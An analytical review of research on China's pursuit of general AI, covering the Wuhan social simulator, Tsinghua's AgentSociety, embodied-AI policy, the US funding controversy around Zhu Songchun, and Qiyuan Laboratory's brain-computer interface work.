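The institute's main project is a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), a computer model of a society in which AI agents stand in for people. Wu said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and Zhu presented version 1.0 that October. Zhu said it would let social scientists run experiments they cannot run on a real population, and would help officials manage large cities by giving early warnings and monitoring people's movements. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, said in March 2025 that the simulator builds a virtual society of millions and projects the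 long-term effects of policy decisions.

According to Hannas and colleagues, the industrial and social projects "came together" at the October 2024 forum where Zhu spoke. The forum's title referred to data, industry and social governance. However, the PKU-Wuhan Institute hosted it, and Hannas and colleagues name no participant from CASIA. The remaining evidence for a single project is that both institutes are in the same district.

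The two also differ technically. Zidong Taichu is a large generative model, the kind of AI that the study says China is looking beyond. Hannas and colleagues argue that CASIA's version is different because its research centre wants to build "evolvable" AI for "open and complex environments". Those words come from a mission statement on a website and do not explain how the model would keep learning after training. The case for a new kind of AGI therefore depends mainly on the simulator.

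### Five claims and their sources

Most of the study's sources are Chinese newspapers, press releases and institute websites. The most official one is NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), a call for research proposals that CSET has translated into English.

| Claim | Main sources cited | Inference added |
|---|---|---|
| The state backs the simulator | NSFC's 2025 guide | A research topic on simulation refers to the Wuhan system |
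| A national rollout will follow | Institute website, undated pamphlet | A slogan and a diagram express a government plan |
| The simulator is a path to AGI | Local and science newspapers, BIGAI press release | The AI will learn from the city and improve itself |
| Party values are built in | A paper on testing AGI, CSET's January 2025 report | "Values" in the design of agents are the Party's priorities |
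| BIGAI changed the project's direction | CSET's 2023 profile of BIGAI | The order of events shows the cause |

Hannas and colleagues say that the NSFC guide "confirmed" state backing for the social simulator by inviting proposals on the "credible generation of multi-agent simulation scenarios driven by physical processes". The guide does not mention Wuhan, BIGAI or a social simulator. The topic is one of nine eligible for about six grants of around 3 million yuan ($420,000) each, so it may not have received one. Any funded work would start in January 2026, more than a year after version 1.0 appeared.

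The study also calls the document a guide for AGI research. NSFC describes the programme's subject as "explainable and generalizable" AI. The programme's other topics include the diagnosis of rare diseases and proteins that tolerate high temperatures.

The claim is still probably true, because the study contains better evidence for it. A state university leads the institute, and according to an endnote, a body called the National Intelligent Social Governance Experimental Comprehensive Base backed the October 2024 forum. These facts establish administrative control and some official support, but not how much money the simulator has received or whether a central ministry asked for it.

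**National rollout.** Wuhan AI Research, CASIA's institute, describes itself as "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country". It does not run the simulator, and any company with national ambitions might use the same slogan. A diagram in the PKU-Wuhan Institute's pamphlet shows that the institute hopes to extend its work from communities to cities and then to "country and civilization".

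Hannas and colleagues add that China usually tries out national technology schemes in one place first, and that at least two earlier ones started in Wuhan. Their endnote supports only one of these, a network of innovation service centres that began there in 1987. The other was a scheme of innovation zones, in which Wuhan's zone came second, after Beijing's. The study's recommendations still refer to the central government's "plan to deploy the system elsewhere in China", without citing any central government document containing one.

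The simulator's makers connect it with general AI, and Zhu calls it "a general-purpose intelligent agent on a social scale", but evidence that it becomes more intelligent by learning from city life is missing. For that to happen, data on what people do would have to go back into the AI's training, and someone would have to check that its general abilities improved. The statements that Hannas and colleagues quote describe a tool for testing policies. A weather model may also forecast better as it takes in fresh data every day, without coming closer to general intelligence.

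**Party values.** In Zhu's designs, values motivate an agent. An agent that values company, for example, would look for other agents. The standards include "social value" and "group value". Hannas and colleagues say that these values serve partly to protect the Party's priorities. A system for governing Chinese cities would probably follow Party policy, but the study does not quote a specification, test or instruction that sets out the simulator's political values. The claim is therefore a prediction based on the nature of China's government.

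Hannas and colleagues think CASIA was probably planning its industrial platform before BIGAI opened in September 2020. They conclude that the later move toward governing a whole city was "almost certainly catalyzed by BIGAI's rise" and by Zhu's influence. BIGAI clearly has a role in the simulator, since Zhu is the project's chief scientist and Chen speaks for it. But "almost certainly" is much too strong for the wider claim that BIGAI changed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' own vision. They support that claim only with their earlier profile of BIGAI, and if the platform and the simulator are separate projects, there was no change of vision to explain.

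### What the Tsinghua simulator does

The study also cites *AgentSociety*, a February 2025 paper by Piao, Yan and colleagues at Tsinghua University, as "continued algorithmic development of the social simulator" and as a further sign that Wuhan is the start of a national effort. *AgentSociety* describes a different system, which simulated more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. All 16 authors give Tsinghua as their affiliation, and the paper does not mention Wuhan or BIGAI.

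Each agent has a written profile with an age, a job and a personality, along with changing emotions, needs and opinions. A language model generates the agent's next action from this description. The agents live in a model city with real street maps, companies, taxes, a bank and a messaging network.

Suppose an agent is hungry. The language model decides that it should eat out and how far it is willing to travel. A standard formula from geography, the gravity model, then picks the restaurant:

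*P*ⱼ = (*S*ⱼ / *D*ⱼᵝ) / Σₖ (*S*ₖ / *D*ₖᵝ)

*P*ⱼ is the probability of choosing restaurant *j*, *S* is a restaurant's attractiveness, *D* is its distance, and *β* sets how strongly distance deters people. The denominator adds up the scores of all the restaurants in range. If *β* = 2, a restaurant with attractiveness 1 that is 1 km away scores 1, and one with attractiveness 2 that is 2 km away scores 0.5, so the agent picks the nearer one two times in three. Piao and colleagues use the formula partly because it needs less computing than querying the language model.

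The agents still rely on the language model for nearly everything else. Performance tests used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and waiting for its answers was the main limit on the simulator's speed. The agents keep a diary of events that affects their later choices, but the paper describes no retraining of the model.

The paper is therefore evidence against the claim that social simulators are an alternative to language models. It is consistent with a weaker claim that Hannas and colleagues also make, that Chinese researchers are adding new components to such models. In March 2025, Zhu described his own relationship with large models as "symbiosis". But this approach is not unique to China. Piao and colleagues credit Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in the United States, with the pioneering work on agents of this kind.

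Most of the experiments concern American events. In one, agents discussed gun control. When they heard only from agents who agreed with them, 52% became more extreme, compared with 39% in a group without such restrictions. Of the agents who heard only opposing views, 89% became more moderate. In another, 1,000 agents lived through Hurricane Dorian in Columbia, South Carolina. The share who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30% and then recovered, roughly matching real travel data. These matches are less impressive than they look, because the language model's training data may have included accounts of the hurricane and research on polarisation.

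The study's concern about social control has a firmer basis. Hannas and colleagues note that the Tsinghua team studied "the spread of inflammatory messages", which they say "hints at where the project may be headed". The experiment is more troubling than this suggests. It used the case of a woman found chained in a hut near Xuzhou, which caused a public outcry in China in 2022. A simulated platform scanned the agents' messages and tried two ways of stopping the ones it classed as inflammatory. Suspending accounts that kept sharing them worked better than cutting the connection between sender and receiver.

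The researchers then interviewed the agents, who said they had shared the messages out of sympathy, out of a duty to inform others, and to make institutions respond. So some of the messages the platform suppressed were appeals for officials to act. Piao and colleagues recommend such simulators for "policy making and social management". The study is good evidence that researchers at a leading state university are working on tools that could help censors, but it does not show that any authority has used them, and it has little to do with AGI.

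### Zhu's denial and the press coverage

Chinese cities already have "city brains", which combine data from cameras, traffic systems and public services, and "digital twins", which are virtual copies of a city. Hannas and colleagues link the Wuhan project to both and call the connection "hard to ignore". An endnote in the study quotes an earlier statement by Zhu on the institute's website that the simulator is neither a city brain nor a city digital twin.

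In his denial, Zhu says only that the simulator is a different kind of product, which leaves open whether it uses data from city surveillance systems. Chen said that it uses "digital twin technology", and Zhu mentioned monitoring the movement of people. A connection is plausible, but the study does not identify any camera network, police database or city brain that supplies the simulator with data.

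*Newsweek* profiled the study. CSET's notice of the article emphasises the lesson for American policy and quotes Hannas as saying that "competing approaches are needed", not only more data centres. In July, *The Washington Times* (2025) called the work in Wuhan one of China's most aggressive efforts to reach AGI. The story drew on a CSET presentation, so it does not independently confirm the study. When the newspaper asked the Chinese government about its AGI plans, the embassy in Washington replied that China balances development with security and has ethical guidelines for AI, but did not address Wuhan.

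### What Wuhan has put into use

The computing centres and Zidong Taichu are in use, and the simulator had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. In March 2025 the East Lake zone and two companies, HEC and AgiBot, set up a centre to collect data for training robots. A provincial centre for humanoid robots was fully operating by June.

That September, researchers from Peking University visited Wuhan to study what they called the "Optics Valley Model" of AI governance. Optics Valley is another name for the East Lake zone. Peking University's *Professor Wang Dong’s Research Team Conducts Survey in Wuhan* (2025) reports that they met officials and staff at the PKU-Wuhan Institute and toured a residential community that belongs to the National Intelligent Social Governance Experimental Base. The visit confirms that the base includes a real neighbourhood, but the university's report does not mention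 the simulator.

None of these accounts establishes that the simulator was helping to run Wuhan by late 2026, or that another city had adopted it. But CSET's wording became firmer. In May 2025 the authors wrote about what would happen "if the Wuhan AGI project succeeds". By December, in *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas and colleagues referred to "the Chinese government's formal rollout" of the simulator, but described no new use of it.

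### The embodied AI report

The December report covers all of China rather than one city. In it, Hannas and colleagues argue that the country has adopted embodied AI as a route to AGI. Embodied AI learns by acting through a body in a real or simulated environment. They extend the term to robots, drones, self-driving cars, household appliances and the Wuhan simulator, a definition so broad that it makes a national trend easy to find.

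Embodied AI has official support. It first appeared in the Government Work Report in March 2025, and that October the Party's Central Committee included it among several technologies to develop faster. Some documents also mention AGI directly. In October 2024 the National Library of Standards issued a scale for grading embodied AI whose highest level, G5, is AGI. Participants in a national conference in March 2025 called embodied AI "an important technical path to achieve AGI". These are the report's best evidence of an AGI goal, although the grading scale does not commit anyone to reaching its highest level.

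The report also lists innovation centres in nine cities, including these:

| City | Centre | Main backers | Work described in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Embodied Intelligent Robot Innovation Center | Central and local government, Xiaomi, Ubtech | Robot software, standards and shared training data |
| Shanghai | Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center | Central and local government | A simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot |
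| Ningbo | Zhejiang Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | City government, Zhejiang University | A humanoid robot accurate to 0.1 mm |
| Shenzhen | Two Huawei innovation centres | Huawei | Support for local robotics companies |
| Nanjing | Embodied Intelligent Robot Application Center | Huaxia Robot | Large-scale data collection |
| Wuhan | Robot data collection centre | HEC, AgiBot, the East Lake zone | Data for training robots |

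This is solid evidence of state funding and planning for robotics. The report does not list AGI among the aims of these robot centres. The largest city plan it describes, Beijing's for 2025 to 2027, targets 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

The paper counts add little. Tsinghua leads with 43 papers on embodied AI between January 2022 and September 2025, followed by Peking University with 26. Hannas and colleagues say a brief rise in early 2023 coincided with the opening of the Beijing and Shanghai centres, but their own timeline dates the Beijing centre to November 2023, too late to have caused the rise.

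Embodied AI is also less of an alternative to language models than the report implies. The industry ministry's 2023 guidance on humanoid robots calls for a robot "brain" based on large models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming agrees that a language model can serve as a robot's brain. Hannas and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will "simply lead to greater functionality for robots".

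### Commercial reasons for building robots

China has strong reasons to invest in robots apart from AGI. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that specialises in China, points to a growing labour shortage, rising wages and a policy of keeping whole supply chains inside the country. It lists economic growth, military power and "possibly" AGI among the benefits that policymakers see in embodied AI.

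The spending also began before the recent interest in AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence* describes a robotics plan from December 2021 that aimed for annual growth of more than 20% and global leadership by 2025. A plan from January 2023 promoted robots in factories, hospitals, logistics and schools. Most of the robots China has installed would not help with AGI. They are fixed machines that do one job, according to MERICS. China made only 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, though that was about 90% of the world's total.

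In *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) take a view between the two. They argue that Beijing expects real dominance in AI to come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. A government could believe that and invest heavily in robots without aiming for AGI.

Hannas and colleagues see no conflict between commercial and AGI goals, since a robot that can switch between jobs needs more general intelligence than one that only welds doors. The goals are compatible, but if China would buy the robots for commercial reasons alone, the purchases are not evidence of an AGI policy. Better evidence would be state funding for work with no obvious commercial use, or official tests of whether robots were gaining general abilities.

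Hannas told The Washington Times that 30% to 40% of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to approaches other than large models, but he based this on the number of funding items he had seen, not on their value. In the NSFC guide alone, planned grants range from 400,000 to 12 million yuan, and one of the largest is for a new design of general-purpose large model.

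## Zhu Songchun and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

Zhu Songchun, the chief scientist of the Wuhan simulator, spent almost three decades in the United States before he moved to Beijing in 2020. Journalists and members of Congress argue that American taxpayers paid for research that now helps his institute, BIGAI, pursue AGI for China. The American funding and the Chinese state's support for BIGAI are well documented, but what Zhu took with him, and whether China's military has used it, is much less clear.

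### From Los Angeles to Beijing

Zhu was born in 1968 in Ezhou, a city near Wuhan. According to his CV in Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*, he earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1996, worked at Brown, Stanford and Ohio State, and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002. His field was computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2003 he shared the Marr Prize, then the field's highest honour, for a method of breaking an image into visual patterns.

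While at UCLA, Zhu also founded the Lotus Hill Institute in Ezhou, a non-profit that collected images and employed people to label the objects in them. Researchers use such labelled images to train and test vision systems.

In September 2020 Zhu joined Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university was already working with the Beijing city government and the central government to set up BIGAI, according to Peking University's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun return to China from US* (2020), which reprints a South China Morning Post story. Zhu said he had old friends at both Peking and Tsinghua but chose Peking for its strength in the humanities and social sciences, because AI could not be separated from philosophy.

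BIGAI opened later that year. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its backers are the city government, the science ministry and the education ministry, and its partners are Peking and Tsinghua universities. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page version of a 2023 study, describes a building with room for 1,000 staff and calls BIGAI the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. Given that stated mission, 通用人工智能 clearly means AGI in BIGAI's case.

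### Small data, big tasks

Zhu describes most modern AI as "big data, small task", meaning that engineers train a system on a huge number of examples to do one thing, such as recognising faces. He wants "small data, big task", in which a system learns from few examples, as a child does, and applies what it learns to many problems. CSET reports that BIGAI chose not to build very large language models and draws on research into cognition and neuroscience instead.

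Zhu's theory describes an agent by its cognitive architecture (C), its abilities (U) and its values (V). The architecture is the way the agent organises information and makes decisions, and the abilities include perception, language and movement. BIGAI describes the values as the source of the agent's motivation.

Suppose an agent is playing with blocks and sees milk on the floor. Its architecture connects the milk with the risk that someone will slip, and its abilities let it find a cloth and wipe the floor. Because its values rank a safe floor above the game, it gives itself the job of cleaning up, whereas a chatbot would normally wait for someone to ask. With different values, the same agent would go on playing. Its independence is limited, however, because people designed the values it starts with.

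BIGAI demonstrates the theory with Tong Tong, a simulated girl named after the first character of 通用 ("general"). Zhu described how the project grew in an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Tong Tong began in a small room with toys on a table and learned to pick them up and stack them. The team then added a larger room to move about in, a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, simulated parents and grandparents, a younger brother and a kindergarten. The latest setting is a town, where Tong Tong has to deal with different residents to solve a problem.

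Version 3.0 of Tong Tong appeared in March 2026. In July, Tencent's technology news service reported that some of its abilities matched those of a child of five or six in the team's own tests. Zhu calls Tong Tong "really the first AGI agent", but a system at that level falls far short of human ability at most cognitive tasks. It also operates in a simulated world, where objects and people behave as the software allows, so a real kitchen would be a much harder test.

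### The $30 million

Zhu became a political subject in November 2023, when Newsweek published *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, an investigation by the journalist Didi Kirsten Tatlow. Tatlow (2023) reported that research led by Zhu had received at least $30 million in US federal grants. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa and a critic of the funding, writes in *Terminating AI Funding to Our Adversaries* that the sum covers about two decades and that the money since 2001 came from the Army, the Navy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA.

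The $30 million therefore seems to be the combined value of the projects Zhu led, or about $1.5 million a year. It is not the amount Zhu himself received, though the Washington Times (2024) made this unclear by writing that he had "collected" it. American universities normally receive federal research grants on a scientist's behalf, keep part for overheads and spend the rest on staff, students and equipment. Several universities may divide the money in a joint project.

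Zhu's CV and the later political statements show how different the awards were:

| Award | Date | Zhu's role |
|---|---|---|
| Navy Young Investigator Award and NSF Career Award | 2001 | Individual awards for his research |
| MURI programme on understanding scenes | 2010–2015 | Principal investigator of a team |
| MURI programme on visual common sense | 2016–2021 | Principal investigator of a team |
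| Two Navy grants, $1.2 million in total | 2021 | In dispute |

MURI is a Pentagon program for large projects that usually combine several disciplines and universities. The Pentagon likewise noted that the disputed grants involved many researchers.

The two grants from 2021 matter most to the critics because Zhu had left for China the year before. They make up about 4% of the $30 million. Ernst calls Zhu the principal investigator on both, while the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) refers to a project "once led by" him. If Ernst is right, the Navy was funding research under a scientist who was already running a Chinese state-backed institute, which would be a serious failure of oversight. If someone else had taken over, the Navy was funding a Californian laboratory to continue without him, which would be fairly ordinary. The two public statements do not settle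 who was in charge, but the grant records should.

### The institute, the post and the talent plan

Tatlow reported that Zhu kept receiving Pentagon money while he set up a "parallel institute" near Wuhan, took a post at a university that supports military research and joined a talent plan. The institute, Lotus Hill, dates from 2004 or 2005 and gave Zhu a second base, in China, for most of his time at UCLA. An investigator would need invoices, shared staff or data transfers between Lotus Hill and UCLA to show that American grants paid for the institute's work.

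The university is the Beijing Institute of Technology, where Ernst says Zhu was an adviser. It is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, which makes this the closest documented tie between Zhu and the Chinese defence sector. Tatlow describes the university's primary goal as supporting military research, and Joske's figures for defence research at the Seven Sons make that description reasonable. However, the tie is classed as a personnel link, and an adviser's work at a defence university may range from helping to design weapons to giving occasional lectures on computer vision.

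Talent plans are Chinese state schemes that recruit scientists working abroad, often with money, laboratories and part-time posts. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which the House committees say Zhu joined in 2010. Tatlow writes that its members "are tasked with" transferring knowledge and technology to China. John Brown, the FBI's assistant director for counterintelligence, made a weaker claim, telling the Senate that participants "are often incentivized" to transfer their research, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China*. The Chinese embassy in Washington disputed such descriptions.

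Membership was legal in 2010, and many American universities then encouraged partnerships with China. Congress began to worry about the plans in 2019, according to *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024). Starting in August 2024, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred federal agencies from funding members of "malign" talent programmes. Zhu's earlier membership is best judged by whether he told UCLA and his funders about it when their rules required him to. The House committee's public announcement did not address this.

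### The congressional inquiry

On 17 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee, and four Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an inquiry. They wrote to UCLA, NSF and the Pentagon. As McKenzie summarises the letters, the lawmakers asked for:

- extensive information on Zhu's research and grants
- each organisation's policies on conflicts of interest and oversight
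- details of any researchers at UCLA, or with NSF or Pentagon funding, who lived in China or had ties to the Communist Party.

The request for names extended well beyond Zhu. Its phrase "ties to the Communist Party" could apply to almost anyone with a post at a Chinese public university, since every such university has a Party committee.

The funders gave partial answers. NSF had already told Newsweek that it learned of the risks "near the end range" of Zhu's funding. After the letters arrived, Rebecca Keiser, NSF's head of research security, told The Washington Times that the agency could now detect talent plan memberships that researchers had not disclosed, and that it referred such cases to its inspector general. She did not say that Zhu's case was one of them. The Pentagon had defended its funding to Newsweek, saying that international collaboration helps the United States recruit top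 scientists, including from China, and that the Pentagon has "comprehensive disclosure requirements". It declined to answer The Washington Times's questions about the inquiry and said it replied to Congress directly. UCLA did not respond.

Later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation used the case to argue for wider reform, calling the government's vetting of research "broken" in its commentary *Why Is US Funding Research to Help China* (2024). Ernst asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate how much defence money had reached Chinese laboratories over ten years.

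The House committees do not appear to have published findings about Zhu, and American prosecutors do not appear to have charged him. The inquiry therefore left the main factual questions open, including who led the 2021 grants and what Zhu had disclosed.

### Zhu on the race and on "AGI" as a sales pitch

Zhu describes the contest over AGI as largely an American narrative. In the January 2025 interview that Yuan reported, he urged China to explore several paths to general AI. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he argued that the United States needed a new strategic "anchor" for its competition with China after 2016 and chose AGI. He said Silicon Valley promoted the race to attract investment, Wall Street to raise share prices, and Washington to gain an advantage over China.

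He thinks the resulting boom is a bubble that will burst, but that the United States will keep the data centres, power supplies and skilled people it paid for. He compares this with the fibre-optic cables left over from the internet bubble of 1999.

Zhu told CGTN that most businesspeople who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and are "entrepreneurs who try to use AGI as a term for fundraising". He gave Tencent's reporter a stricter definition, under which a true AGI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, set its own tasks, and act on values about what it should and should not do. He accepts that large language models are useful for writing and coding, but says that making them bigger will not turn them into AGI.

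Zhu is right that a company can profit from a vague promise of AGI. But he has a stake in the argument too, since BIGAI competes with language-model developers for money, staff and official attention. Tencent's reporter pointed out that Tong Tong had not yet become a working business. Zhu's technical case is also weaker now that language models can prove major theorems.

In his speech, Zhu rejects the American version of the race but urges China to take the "strategic initiative" in AGI and develop its own narrative, which is consistent with what he told Chinese officials earlier. The speech does not support the view that he stands outside national competition.

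### The comparison with the atomic bomb

At the 2023 meeting of China's top political advisory body, Zhu urged the government to make AGI a strategic goal on the scale of "two bombs, one satellite". That programme gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite in the 1960s and 1970s. According to CSET's summary, he compared the "strategic importance" of the two. Tatlow and the House committee use the narrower phrase "military importance". Chinese officials remember the programme as both a military success and proof that a poor country could catch up by concentrating its best scientists on one task.

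The translations of another remark also differ. In the House committee's letter, Zhu says that if China leads in "truly universal intelligence", it will "become the winner" of international technological competition. Ernst quotes what seems to be the same sentence, but with "artificial general intelligence" and "a winning hand". Ernst's wording implies a strong advantage rather than a final victory.

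Either version shows that Zhu considers AGI a source of national power and wants the state to pay for it. That is evidence of intent, and it makes BIGAI hard to describe as an ordinary university laboratory. It is weaker evidence of a plan to build weapons, because a scientist asking a government for a lot of money will naturally choose the most admired precedent available. Zhu says in the 2026 speech that Washington has its own "AI Manhattan Project", and few people would take that phrase to mean that every American AI researcher is working on weapons.

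The comparison also shows only what Zhu asked for. Three years later, general AI took up part of one sentence in the five-year plan.

### Published papers and people who move

The Pentagon classes much of the university research it funds as "fundamental research". Defense News' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) defines this as work that researchers can publish and that may have defence applications. In 2019, for example, Zhu's team published a DARPA-funded paper on how robots can earn people's trust by explaining what they are doing. Because the paper was public, engineers in China or at American arms companies could have read it whether Zhu lived in Los Angeles or Beijing.

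Hannas also told Newsweek, in a remark quoted in CSET's *Pentagon Faces Questions for Funding Top Chinese AI Scientist*, that "we don't embargo basic science in any field". He was describing how China fills gaps in its own research by taking what it needs from abroad. His concern, then, is with an open system working as designed, rather than with theft.

Researchers know things that their papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to run a large laboratory. The critics have better evidence on this point. Ernst reports that six of the seven investigators on a 2020 robotics study funded by DARPA and the Navy now work at BIGAI. CSET found that the institute had recruited about 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. According to The Washington Times, many came from Zhu's UCLA team, and other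 UCLA researchers continued to write papers with BIGAI. American money helped to train a group that now works for a Chinese state-backed institute.

Zhu's return to China may not have been a net loss for the United States, which had his research and teaching at UCLA for 18 years after China had paid for his first degree. His return was also unusual. Defense News cites figures from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, on about 100 Chinese-origin AI scholars who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 87% of them were still in the United States in 2025. A policy that drove such researchers away might lose the United States more knowledge than it protected.

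In its announcement, the House committee did not make the more serious allegation that Zhu took restricted technology, or unpublished code and data that he had no right to take.

Military use is also undocumented. CSET's summary of its BIGAI study, the House committee's announcement and Ernst's article mention no PLA contract, customer or weapon. In his 2026 speech, Zhu listed government, commercial and civilian uses for BIGAI's platform. "Government" could include the police or the security services, and both would be interested in a system that understands scenes and people's intentions.

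Ernst quotes grant descriptions that mention robots for Pentagon tasks and systems for "intelligence and surveillance". These suggest that the American funders expected the research to have military value, and so that China's military might well find it useful, though applicants for defence money have an incentive to promise defence uses. Ernst writes that the most tangible result of the Pentagon's spending on Zhu may be an android called Tony that folds laundry, and she concedes that the spending produced nothing like an army of killer robots.

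### The China Initiative and the case for disclosure

Critics say investigations like this one treat Chinese ancestry, or a decision to return to China, as grounds for suspicion. They point to the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering education magazine, reports that the department challenged all 93 US attorneys and 56 FBI field offices to look for Chinese economic espionage. Attorney General Jeff Sessions named "research labs and universities" among the targets. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

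According to Defense News, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. About 23 of the initiative's 77 cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding. In many of these cases, the rules had not required disclosure, or the partner or funding did not exist.

A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme. According to Defense News, he was the only professor a jury found guilty, but a jury also convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2022. The courts later threw out Tao's convictions. Others pleaded guilty, including a rheumatology professor at Ohio State University whose case appears in a list kept by the University of Virginia. Prosecutors accused him of using $4.1 million in federal health grants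 to develop expertise in China while hiding a job there.

Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blames the failed cases on investigators who inferred a security risk from co-authorship, affiliation or nationality, and mistook old connections for active partnerships. Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum fears that the Pentagon's new automated vetting will lead to ethnic profiling. American suspicion benefited China in the 1950s, when the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged Communist sympathies. He went on to lead China's missile programme and became one of the most important scientists in "two bombs, one satellite".

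The evidence about Zhu is stronger than in the weakest China Initiative cases, because most of it concerns his own actions. He founded an institute, joined a talent plan, advised a defence university and lobbied for a national AGI programme. Some of the rhetoric around the case still relies on guilt by association. Ernst, for instance, mentions that Zhu's later institute is in Wuhan and then brings up the coronavirus laboratory there, which has nothing to do with AI.

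Defenders of disclosure rules answer that these are the fair alternative to profiling. Every applicant, of any origin, has to list outside jobs and funding, and officials can judge any conflict of interest before releasing the money. Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, broke the same rules. David Cattler, a former head of the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, told Defense News that the goal "cannot be to close the U.S. research system altogether". Jeffrey Stoff, who co-wrote the Hoover study of CASIA, wants more human reviewers who know Chinese, because software cannot recognise every harmful tie.

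This defence works only if someone reads the forms. In May 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had two people to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards. About 80% of the sampled Air Force transactions lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. DARPA, one of Zhu's funders, had not done the required annual checks on whether researchers named in progress reports belonged to banned talent programmes. The Pentagon responded in January 2026 by ordering a common database of grants and automated vetting.

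## Brain-computer interfaces and Qiyuan Laboratory

Zhu has explained his aims in years of speeches and interviews, but Qiyuan Laboratory (启元实验室), a state AI institute in Beijing, has disclosed far less about its work on brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a machine. *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*, a March 2025 Jamestown Foundation study by the independent analyst Matthew Gabriel Cazel Brazil, describes the laboratory as a prominent part of China's "defense technology ecosystem". The study relies mainly on evidence about Qiyuan's leaders, its hiring and how few of its staff name it as their employer online.

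### How the devices work

A non-invasive interface measures brain activity from outside the skull, usually with scalp electrodes that record electrical signals (electroencephalography, or EEG). It is cheap and needs no surgery, but the signals are faint and blurred. In *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the neurotechnology specialist Jennifer Wang compares the method to "listening to a concert through walls".

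One common brain-computer interface design uses squares that flicker on a screen at different rates. The visual part of the brain responds at the rate of the square the person is looking at, and a computer detects that rhythm in the EEG. A 2023 system from Tianjin University lets users choose among 216 squares, which stand for letters, syllables and commands. Each choice carries at most log₂ 216, or about 7.8 bits of information. Conventional EEG systems transmitted a few bits or tens of bits a minute, enough for a few such choices at best. Machine learning has since raised the rate at least tenfold.

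An invasive interface has electrodes inside the skull, where they record much more detail and can also stimulate chosen neurons. However, the surgery can damage the brain, as a scientist explains in *China moves ahead with research into brain-computer interfaces* (Yan, 2025). As a compromise, a team at Nankai University passed electrodes through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in a monkey's brain, and in 2023 reported that the monkey could control a robotic arm.

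*Mind Over Matter* (Siddiqui, 2025) reports that a man who had lost all four limbs learned to play chess and racing games with his mind in China's first clinical trial of an invasive interface. By March 2026 China had more than ten trials running, as many as the United States, and researchers planned to recruit over 50 patients that year. Fine Day Radio's *Chinese expert predicts brain computer technology rollout within five years* adds that paralysed people and amputees in recent studies had regained some movement or steered robotic limbs and wheelchairs. These are large gains for the patients, but a healthy person can do the same things faster by hand.

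### The general in charge

Qiyuan's leader is Liao Xiangke, a PLA major general who also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. This senior personnel link makes it likely that the PLA knows what Qiyuan does and can influence its priorities, but it does not show that the PLA funds the laboratory or uses its brain research.

Liao's computing experience is also an ordinary reason to appoint him. A large AI laboratory needs very powerful computers, and he is responsible for some of China's best known. In November 2024 he said that Qiyuan's main focus was large language models. The Jamestown Foundation reports this remark but also says that Qiyuan "appears to be" the Chinese laboratory most focused on brain-computer interfaces.

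The study's conclusion describes another direct link, a 2021 paper that Qiyuan published with a Tsinghua laboratory and a centre of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The paper was about how American national laboratories manage shared resources, so it is evidence of contact with the PLA but not of joint brain research.

The study also cites Qiyuan's mission statement, which commits it to reflecting the national will and serving national strategy, but this would fit any state laboratory. It also cites Qiyuan's joint training of doctoral students with the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence. This is a tie to a defence university, but Qiyuan has similar arrangements with universities outside that group.

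### What the job advertisements show

Between June 2022 and February 2025, Qiyuan advertised for neuroimaging specialists, for biologists and computer scientists who knew neuroscience, and for people to run biological experiments. By March 2025 it was seeking interns in brain-computer interfaces and a supervisor for an animal-testing facility. These openings are good evidence that Qiyuan was building a neuroscience laboratory.

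The hiring is weaker evidence of a large brain-computer interface programme. In the study's list, only the internships mention interfaces by name, and most of the other recruits could work on brain-inspired algorithms instead. The Jamestown Foundation says that hiring increased from 2023 but gives no yearly count of advertisements.

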